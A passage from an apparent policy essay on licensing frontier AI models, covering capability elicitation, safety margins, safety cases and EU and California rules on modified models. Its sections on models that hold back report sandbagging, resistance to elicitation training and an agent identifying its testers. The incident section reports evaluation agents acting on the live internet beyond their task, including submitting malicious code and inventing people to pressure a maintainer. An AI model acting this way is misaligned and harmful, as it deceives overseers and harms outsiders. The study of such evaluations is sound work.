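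A standard based on the best available methods can require different tests from one based on a plausible attacker. Almost no criminal could use OpenAI's in-house training methods, so a test that uses them may exceed what a plausible attacker could do. A test can also fall short of what an attacker could do, because a state can far outspend the testers.

The main argument for matching testers' elicitation to what a plausible attacker could do is that it keeps licensing decisions proportionate to the risk. If only a leading AI company could bring out a dangerous ability, refusing the licence may protect nobody, since such a company could train a dangerous model of its own. Specifying the attacker also gives testers a definite target.

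However, regulators know little about what attackers can do, and techniques spread quickly. A scaffold that takes specialists months to develop may be free to download a year later, and coding agents can already design scaffolds. A test modelled on a lone criminal would also have missed the hacking skill that Moonshot added to Kimi K3 during ordinary product development.

How hard testers try to elicit a model's capabilities should probably depend on whether the licensee can take the model back. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw a feature if customers turn out to be more skilled than the testers assumed, so it may be reasonable to test only what a plausible attacker could do. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so there is a strong case for testing it with the best methods anyone has, including expensive fine-tuning.

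Pollution regulators have used "best available" standards for decades. Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies an industry and identifies the best treatment technology that its plants can afford. It then sets numerical discharge limits based on that technology's performance, which plants can meet by any method. Under the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, a technique counts as available only if the industry can use it on economically viable terms and the operator can reasonably get access to it.

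Whether cleaner equipment is "available" to a factory depends on the operator's access and costs, because the operator will use it. But an AI model will mostly be enhanced by people other than the licensee, so a technique should count as available for AI tests if those people can get it, even if the licensee finds it inconvenient or expensive to try.

The incentives are also opposite, because better equipment leaves a factory with less pollution to report, while better elicitation leaves a developer with more danger to report. An inspector can check whether the factory's equipment works by sampling the water downstream, but the only way to check whether a developer tried hard enough at elicitation is for someone else to try harder.

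Pollution standards also show how slowly rules can follow technology. The EPA did not revise its discharge limits for steam power plants between 1982 and 2015. European authorities have four years to update a plant's permit after new conclusions on the best techniques for its main activity. A list of elicitation techniques would go out of date much sooner. A rule that still required the solved examples used in 2022 would lower some newer models' scores.

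The European system's reference documents offer a useful model. Officials, companies and environmental groups draw them up together and revise them from time to time. A licensing law could require the best available elicitation in general terms and leave the methods to a similar document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. That guidance may be the beginning of such a document. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

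### Testers with less time and access than the public

Government testers currently depend on the cooperation of the companies they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. Limited access can leave whole routes to greater capability untested, as it did for METR with GPT-4 and for AISI and CAISI with Kimi K3.

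Time is often short as well. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one simulated network from 10 to 13 November 2026. An older model, GPT-6 Astra, typically needed 42.6 hours to break into the same network. Four days leave room for only two attempts of that length in succession. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they need time for several batches to use what they learn from one to improve the scaffold for the next.

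A licensing law could give testers the access and time they need. It would be harder to give them as many ideas as the public will have. Suppose that 5,000 outside teams work with a model after its release, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of finding an important technique that the testers missed. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent.

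Real teams copy one another and try similar things, so the true chance would be lower. But only one team needs to find a technique, since everyone else can use it once that team publishes it. Regulators can pay for some of this outside skill early. AISI announced a bounty in November 2024 for new evaluations and agent scaffolds that could help it assess dangerous capabilities.

### Models that hold back

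All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model might perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps because it has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. More tokens and better tools would not help much then, and testers might mistake the low score for a limit on the model's capability.

There is some evidence that a model could resist elicitation training. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to underperform on certain tasks, and found that these models could resist one common kind of elicitation training. Training them on examples of good work instead quickly recovered the hidden skill. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show that any released model does. The result is still a good reason for a standard to require more than one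 kind of fine-tuning.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and test environments can contain clues that it is. When AISI ran an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its own research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Testers can compare results under different conditions and look for suspicious gaps, but a regulator shouldn't assume that these checks will always work.

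### An evaluation that reached real people

Tests that imitate real attacks more closely can do more harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation and found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI published an account in August.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices follow from the aim of testing with the best available elicitation, and both were common practice. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in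 a single run.

The most serious case involved an open-source software project. An agent submitted malicious code to it and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

The testers had given the agent the internet access that it used, so it had not escaped from its sandbox. Faulty instructions also contributed in some runs, by leading the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

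This problem also arose outside AISI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring each test as it runs, and reconsidered how it designs the tests. In a later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

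OpenAI was preparing to release Astra in September, during the pause. A licensing authority would have had to either make the company wait until testing was safe again or approve the model on weaker evidence. A law that requires realistic tests should therefore specify what happens when nobody can run them safely.

Making a test safer may also make it slightly worse at measuring what an agent can do. Testers can copy the tools an agent needs into a closed network, but the agent then can't search the internet for a newly published security flaw, as an attacker could. The test report should list internet access among the enhancements left out.

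### What the Zero Energy test showed

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, is a good example of what testing without safeguards can reveal. It imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The earlier network, "The Last Ones", was weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

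Each agent started on a computer with access to the network but no account on its protected systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control over the research division's Windows machines, and it got no further guidance. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The results, which Constantin and other journalists reported on 2 December, were as follows:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
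|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

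The token budget mattered here too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, which AISI had used in its study of larger budgets, would have cut off at least half of the successful runs. Twelve runs at the median price cost only about $2,000. The main expense was the five months of work on the network.

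The result could overstate the danger to a real company for several reasons. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger defences because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most real organisations rely on.

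The same result could also understate what the models can do. Zorz reports that, according to AISI, a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what the models could achieve against this network, and is only a rough guide to what they could achieve against others.

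Because the safeguards were off, the test could not show how hard it would be for a member of the public to get the same help. That limit is reasonable, because a regulator needs to know what the model can do if its safeguards fail and, separately, how likely they are to fail. For an open-weight model, the second question hardly matters, because anyone can remove the refusals.

The result did help to classify the Astra models. OpenAI places a model at its Critical threshold for hacking if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. This is a sensible way to treat an incomplete test, because it puts the burden on showing that the ability is absent. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

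Zero Energy is now of limited use for measuring further growth, because a model that already succeeds every time can't score higher. A new scaffold or further training would show up only as a faster or cheaper attack. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". A licensing authority would have to keep building harder tests, and at five months each it might struggle to keep up with the models.

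### Methods that nobody has invented yet

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test proves a model can do at least what the test showed, but can't prove that it will never do more. Even perfect testing would have no effect on H(t₁) − H(t₀), the growth after approval, because testers can only use elicitation methods that exist at the time.

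A tester in 2020 could have tried every published technique on OpenAI's GPT-3 and would still have missed chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers described in detail only in 2022. The tester would have fully met the standard of best available elicitation, but the reported score would have understated what users could do with the model two years later.

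## Safety margins for enhancements not yet invented

A regulator can allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which developers apply protective measures, such as restricting access, at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. Enhancements could then raise the model's capability somewhat after release without making it dangerous. Similarly, in METR's (2024) example protocol for testing AI agents, the developer raises the model's score to account for future elicitation before comparing it with a threshold.

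### The rule and its quantities

As a licensing rule, the idea is to approve a model only if

c × g(T) < θ,

where c is the tested capability, T is the length of the approval, g(T) is the factor by which capability should grow over that time, and θ is the capability threshold. The growth factor sets the safety margin. If capability could triple, the model has to test at less than a third of the threshold.

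In the earlier notation, c is C(m, e₀, b₀), and the growth factor splits into two parts:

g(T) = [H(t₀) ÷ C(m, e₀, b₀)] × [H(t₀ + T) ÷ H(t₀)].

The first bracket is the elicitation gap, now written as a ratio, which good testing can bring close to 1. The second is growth after approval, which can only be forecast.

The tested capability must be measured on a scale that can be multiplied, such as a time horizon in hours, because a score of 30 percent cannot grow sevenfold. METR's protocol calculates the horizon by sorting tasks into levels. Tasks at the first level take one to four minutes, and those at each later level take about four times as long as those at the level before. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all levels to get a total, L, and the horizon in hours is 4ᴸ ÷ 60. An agent that solves 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the tasks at the first five levels has an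 L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If a safety claim depends on being 95 percent confident that the model is below a threshold, METR tells developers either to repeat the runs until they have that confidence or to treat the model as above the threshold.

The threshold θ should be the lowest score at which an agent could plausibly cause the harm in question. Setting it requires studying how the harm might happen and deciding how much risk to accept. METR gives the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over its whole existence. In 2024 METR had no general method for turning scores into precautions that it felt able to defend. It said only that a horizon below one hour probably meant no more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled up training fourfold. The best models passed one hour some time ago,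 so this bound does not apply to them.

The regulator chooses T. The growth factor is by far the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because it depends on how the model is enhanced. Successive releases of one software repair scaffold produced no significant gain when the model was held fixed, while a larger token budget multiplied some models' time horizons on hacking tasks by seven.

### A worked example

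Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 10 hours, and a model tested with a small token budget has a horizon of 2 hours. With no allowance for growth, the model passes. If the regulator multiplies that horizon by seven to allow for larger budgets, about the effect that AISI measured, the adjusted figure is 14 hours and the model fails.

Whether a shorter approval changes this depends on when the growth happens. If capability grows by the same percentage every month and reaches seven times its starting level after a year, then g(T) = 7^(T/12), with T in months. The table compares this with two cases in which some or all of the growth is available on the day of approval. Each entry is the model's horizon when the approval ends.

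| Length of approval | Steady growth over the year | Threefold at once, the rest over the year | Sevenfold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 hours, pass | 7.4 hours, pass | 14 hours, fail |
| 6 months | 5.3 hours, pass | 9.2 hours, pass | 14 hours, fail |
| 9 months | 8.6 hours, pass | 11.3 hours, fail | 14 hours, fail |
| 12 months | 14 hours, fail | 14 hours, fail | 14 hours, fail |

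With steady growth, the model could be approved for just under ten months. But if people can already afford the larger budget, no approval period is short enough. AISI's result is closer to this second case, since an attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10. The remedy is to run the original test with the larger budget, which would have shown 14 hours straight away, and to keep the margin for enhancements that nobody can test yet.

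Short approvals also tend to postpone a refusal instead of avoiding it. Suppose the regulator approves a model for six months and its capability grows steadily. At renewal the model tests at 5.3 hours, and another six months of growth would take it to 14 hours. The regulator could extend the approval by three months but not by six, unless growth had slowed.

### Forecasting the growth factor

Davidson and colleagues suggested recording how the compute-equivalent gain of the best enhancements rises over time, which would give a rate of improvement for setting safety margins. They also asked whether the total gain has a ceiling, however many enhancements people combine. If it does, a regulator could base the margin on that ceiling instead of forecasting each technique.

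Two researchers, Eli and Joel, tried to estimate the trend for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They extended Davidson and colleagues' data and produced what they call very rough estimates. They mainly concluded that the data are insufficient and that experiments are needed, especially on how well enhancements combine and on benchmarks that measure dangerous abilities directly. Even with a good trend in compute-equivalent gain, the regulator would still face the problem of converting a multiple of training compute into hours, the unit of the threshold.

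METR also ran experiments with GPT-4, and describes its report on them as research that could inform the safety margin for later enhancements. Its *autonomy evals guide* says that such measurements allow rough predictions. But METR found no statistically significant gain from better scaffolds. A regulator that based its margin on that result would have set it far too low for Kimi K3, which Moonshot greatly improved with further training.

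"Expected growth" in a licensing rule should mean a level that growth is unlikely to exceed, and the law would have to say how unlikely. Suppose forecasters think that growth over a year is equally likely to be above or below a factor of 3, with a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 8. For the model tested at 2 hours, the middle forecast is 6 hours, which leads to approval, and the cautious forecast is 16 hours, which leads to refusal. A regulator who always uses the middle forecast will underestimate growth about half the time, even if the forecasters are good.

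### Margins and re-test intervals in company policies

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

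The buffer was mainly meant to stop training from overshooting. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could grow fourfold before its next test, leaving a factor of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. A finished model that narrowly avoided it would keep the full factor of six for later enhancements. That isn't a lot, since several of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a factor of six on some tasks.

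Anthropic created the buffer by setting a low bar for alarm in its tests of autonomous ability. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each try would pass a task about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). This is a sensible allowance for enhancements, since better scaffolds often make a model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do, but nothing in the policy showed that it amounted to a factor of six.

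The policy also covered the possibility that testers had missed something. If a deployed model turned out to be able to pass the tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The company expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of this policy, still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), reports that one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, and those in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic wrote that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods and had relied on observation and rough estimates. The new version of the policy dropped the fixed factor. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had taken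 time from more thorough testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the six-month interval. A model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This left some margin for improvements that thieves or fine-tuning customers might make in the following months, but not for a technique as unexpected as chain-of-thought prompting was in 2022.

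None of these rules is still in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's website still listed it as current on 2 December. It has no numerical buffer and no re-test triggered by effective compute or elapsed months. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If outsiders make an existing model more capable, that alone requires neither analysis. The next Risk Report would have to cover the change, and it could be up to six months away.

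Other companies' wording is no firmer. Stelling and colleagues scored one framework 25 percent on how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The company behind it says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress suggests its safety buffer is too small. It doesn't say which enhancements it considered or how it forecast them.

### Inability safety cases

A margin compares two numbers, but a developer also has to explain why a test score supports a claim about the released model. The developer can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers keep them up to date from the start of development until the system is decommissioned.

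The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains, it claims that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how such an argument might go for hacking:

1. The developer starts from the claim that the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
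2. It identifies the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious harm. One is helping someone without technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that cannot help with the easiest attacks presumably cannot help with harder ones.
3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for each attack, such as challenges from hacking contests, and gives evidence that they are good indicators of real skill.
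4. It tests the model and shows that the model does not raise a person's performance on these tasks to the next level of expertise.

The argument then runs in reverse order, from failure on the tasks to a lack of skill, and from there to an acceptable risk. Each step relies on an assumption, including that the test conditions resemble real use. Later enhancements can make that assumption false. A test with the best scaffold of 2026 resembles real use only until someone publishes a better one. After that, the safety case's conclusion might be false even though every result in it is still accurate.

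A regulator could require the developer to state the margin as a separate claim in the argument, for example that no enhancement likely to appear within a year would multiply the model's horizon by more than three. This would at least make the argument's weakest step explicit, but the evidence for the claim would be no better than the forecasts. Goemans and colleagues prefer thresholds stated in words, because they think linking test results to a numerical level of risk would suggest more rigour than the science can support. The same criticism applies to θ, since someone has to decide how much risk corresponds to 10 hours.

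For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence as well as testing that the developer monitors the model's use and wider threats, will revise the safety case if something new appears, and can respond effectively. The same approach would suit new enhancements, but it seems to be rare so far. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10 percent linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

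Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are too weak at hacking to be dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, so its developer has to rely on safeguards and restricted access. A safety margin for later growth doesn't help when the tested capability is already too high.

### How engineers set margins

US and European rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. Such a small factor can work because engineers measure the loads in flight, break parts in the laboratory to measure their strength, and learn from decades of accidents. The physics also stays the same, so new research cannot make gusts stronger.

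Some engineering margins rest on limited knowledge. When officials set minimum distances between reactors and populated areas in 1962, they could not predict how much radioactive material an accident would release. But researchers could study such releases by experiment, whereas growth in a model's capability after approval depends on what people will invent.

AI regulators could collect the data they lack by re-testing the weights of each approved model every six months with the latest techniques and recording how much its capability had grown. After a few dozen models, they would know how often growth exceeded a factor of two or five. The results might still be a poor guide to the next generation, since newer models have gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

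### What a margin costs

A margin large enough to be safe could block many useful models. With a 10-hour threshold and a sevenfold margin, the regulator would refuse any model that tested above about 1.4 hours. If horizons double every five months, a factor of seven is 2.8 doublings, so the best model that could get approval would be about 14 months behind one that just met the threshold. Some of the refused models would never have become dangerous, and the people denied them would include programmers and network defenders.

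A small margin may be worse than none if people trust it. An official who sees that a model passed comfortably has less reason to keep watching it, and the licensee has an excuse to stop too. One good scaffold or a steep price cut could erase a 1.5-fold margin. A margin measured in hours of autonomous work also doesn't cover narrow enhancements, such as the laboratory robot that let GPT-4 carry out chemical syntheses.

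The burden of a large margin depends on what happens when a model fails to clear it. METR thinks that crossing an early threshold should often lead to a pause and better tests, not to expensive precautions against risks that may not exist. A model inside the margin would then be delayed some weeks for further testing, or approved with conditions, and only a model over the threshold would face refusal. This seems the most workable use of a margin when nobody can justify its exact size. METR also warns that developers would be under pressure to design the new tests to produce the results they want, so independent experts would have to scrutinise them.

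### Larger margins for releases that nobody can reverse

Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer needs less of a buffer if it monitors how people use a model and can stop a dangerous enhancement. For a hosted model, T can therefore be the time the licensee takes to notice growth and respond, which may be much shorter than the licence term. With sevenfold annual growth, a licensee that reliably does both within a month needs a margin of only about 1.2 (7^(1/12) ≈ 1.18), on top of any elicitation gap. It should add some margin for theft, because none of its controls would apply to a stolen copy of the weights.

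For an open-weight model, T is as long as people go on using it. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open release may need more foresight. The growth factor is also larger, because it has to cover fine-tuning by anyone with enough chips. Extending the yearly rate makes little sense here, because sevenfold a year would be 343-fold after three years, and growth would probably slow long before that. The regulator instead needs to know the ceiling on total gains, which nobody has yet measured. If the ceiling were a factor of 20, a 10-hour threshold would rule out publishing any model that tested above 30 minutes.

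That would exclude every leading open-weight model. It may be too strict, because the threshold can also move. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for a model to need fewer precautions later if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find anyway. The company could not count information from other developers' models towards this, since that could have set off a race to the bottom. If software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the model may become less dangerous even as its users get better at using it. This is more plausible for hacking than for biology, where defences such as vaccines take longer to develop and distribute.

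A developer could also get some of the missing evidence before an open release by offering the model as a hosted service for six months, letting outsiders build scaffolds and fine-tune it under supervision, and then having the regulator test it again. The measured growth in capability would replace part of the forecast, but it would not include the effects of modifications that a provider would never allow on its own computers.

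## When the law treats a modifier as a new developer

A safety margin makes the licensee allow in advance for what others may do to its model. A law can also put duties on those who modify the model. The European Union's AI Act treats a company that changes someone else's model heavily enough as the provider of a new one. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission judges the size of a change mainly by the amount of computing used to make it, and has set the threshold so high that few known enhancements would reach it.

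### The one-third rule

The Act's preamble recognises that people may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new model, but the Act does not specify how much change that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, treat a downstream modifier as a provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indication of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

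A modifier may not know the original figure, because the developer has not disclosed it. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the line becomes a third of one of the general thresholds:

- for a model with systemic risk, 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations;
- for any other general-purpose model, 10²³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations.

Oddly, this gives modifiers of the largest models a higher limit if they know how much compute the original training used. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier who knows that may use up to 10²⁵, while one who doesn't may use only a third as much.

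The Commission made the line relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. A common estimate of the training compute for a large language model is 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Further training on D′ tokens costs about 6PD′, so a modifier crosses the line when

6PD′ > 6PD ÷ 3, or D′ > D ÷ 3.

The size of the model cancels out, so the rule depends on the amount of training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so a modifier would have had to train it on more than 100 billion additional tokens to count as a new developer.

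A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has duties only for its own change. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full set of duties, including evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. In its answers to common questions, the Commission describes the duties of modifiers as documentation alone, which is right only for models without systemic risk.

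The one-third threshold does not apply to the original provider. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. A model improved by its own provider therefore never counts as new, but the provider must keep the documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing the risk throughout the lifecycle. On this reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a later stage of Kimi K3, because Moonshot did the further training itself.

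For hosted fine-tuning, the European Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the provider had modified the model. Control of the weights would be an important factor. That will often point to the provider, which is sensible because the provider can see the training job and refuse it.

The rule seems not to have changed in 2026. In May 2026, the official web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the original date and listed no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July update, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same thresholds as the 2025 text. It also covers that summer's amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, and mentions no change for modifiers.

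The guidelines explain to companies how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a model's recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

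### Enhancements that stay below the line

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modifier to become a provider is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For this model, 1 percent is 3 × 10²³ operations, about one thirty-third of the threshold.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations cost between $70 million and $110 million in 2024. At those prices, a modifier would have to spend $7 million to $11 million to reach the threshold, while the 1 percent enhancement would cost $210,000 to $330,000. A seven-figure budget, like that of the attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, would mostly fall below the threshold for a model of this size.

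Prompts, tools, scaffolds and larger token budgets use no training compute, so a training-compute threshold can't cover them, however low it is set. A company that builds a product around someone else's model may become the provider of an AI system, which has separate rules, but it doesn't become the provider of the model.

The Commission's method of counting also leaves out some of what makes fine-tuning effective. A modifier must count the computing used to generate private training data, even data it threw away. But it can leave out the computing used to train a much stronger model whose answers it trains on, as well as the computing used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models.

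Suppose one company adds 30 percent to a model's training compute and publishes the result, and another company then adds the same amount again. Neither has crossed the threshold for being treated as a new developer, although the model has now had 60 percent more training compute than the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't settle whether changes should be added together even when a single company makes them all. It advises modifiers to keep a running total.

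The rule does not cover people who keep their modified version to themselves, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market. A criminal group that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own attacks does not become a provider, though it breaks other laws.

The one-third figure is only an indication, so the European Commission could in principle decide that a change that used much less compute was significant. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3, which made it far better at hacking, would have been a strong candidate for such a decision if another company had done it. However, the Commission has told modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifically above one third, so a company that relied on this would have a good defence.

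### Why the Commission drew it so high

Many people modify AI models, and most of them do nothing dangerous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. If everyone who modified a model had to evaluate their version for systemic risk, small firms would carry most of the burden, and some would give up or ignore the law. The regulator would also have to check thousands of reports, most of them about customer service bots.

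A threshold measured in computing operations gives legal certainty. A modifier can work out before it starts whether it will become a provider, based on which chips it rents and for how long, but it could not know in advance how capable the modified model would be. Many modifiers would also find it hard to assess the risk, since they know little about how the original developer trained the model and may have only remote access to it.

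The most persuasive defence of the high threshold is that the original provider is responsible for modifications below it. The European Commission explains that a modification above one third can change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the provider of a powerful model can try typical fine-tuning and scaffolds in its own tests. On this view, the rule only needs to mark where the original provider's responsibility ends and doesn't need to cover enhancements that use little compute.

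The Act leaves this division of responsibility largely unstated. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for smaller changes, but notes that modifiers have no duty to tell the provider what they changed. It suggests that providers write such a duty into their contracts, along with audit rights and limits on fine-tuning. That may work for hosted models and large business customers, but it will not work for an open-weight model that anyone can download anonymously.

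### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August and was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, was much more explicit about who is responsible for modified models. It would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become a developer in their own right. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified versions, which the bill called derivatives.

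The bill covered scaffolds, because derivatives included copies that someone had given tools or combined with other software. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, even one that a user merely ran with a larger token budget. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol with tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The protocol also had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications. The developer could not release a model if the model or its derivatives posed such a risk. But the duties to report incidents and to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies under the developer's control, so the publisher of an open-weight model did not have to meet them for copies that others ran, which would have been impossible.

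Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $5,000 would then have been neither a derivative nor a new model. This was presumably a drafting mistake, since it would have defeated the purpose of the clause, but a court would have had to resolve it.

SB 1047 used a fixed line where the EU uses a relative one, and the two diverge as models grow:

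| Original training, operations | EU line | SB 1047 line | Enhancement costing 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | model not covered | 3 × 10²³ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

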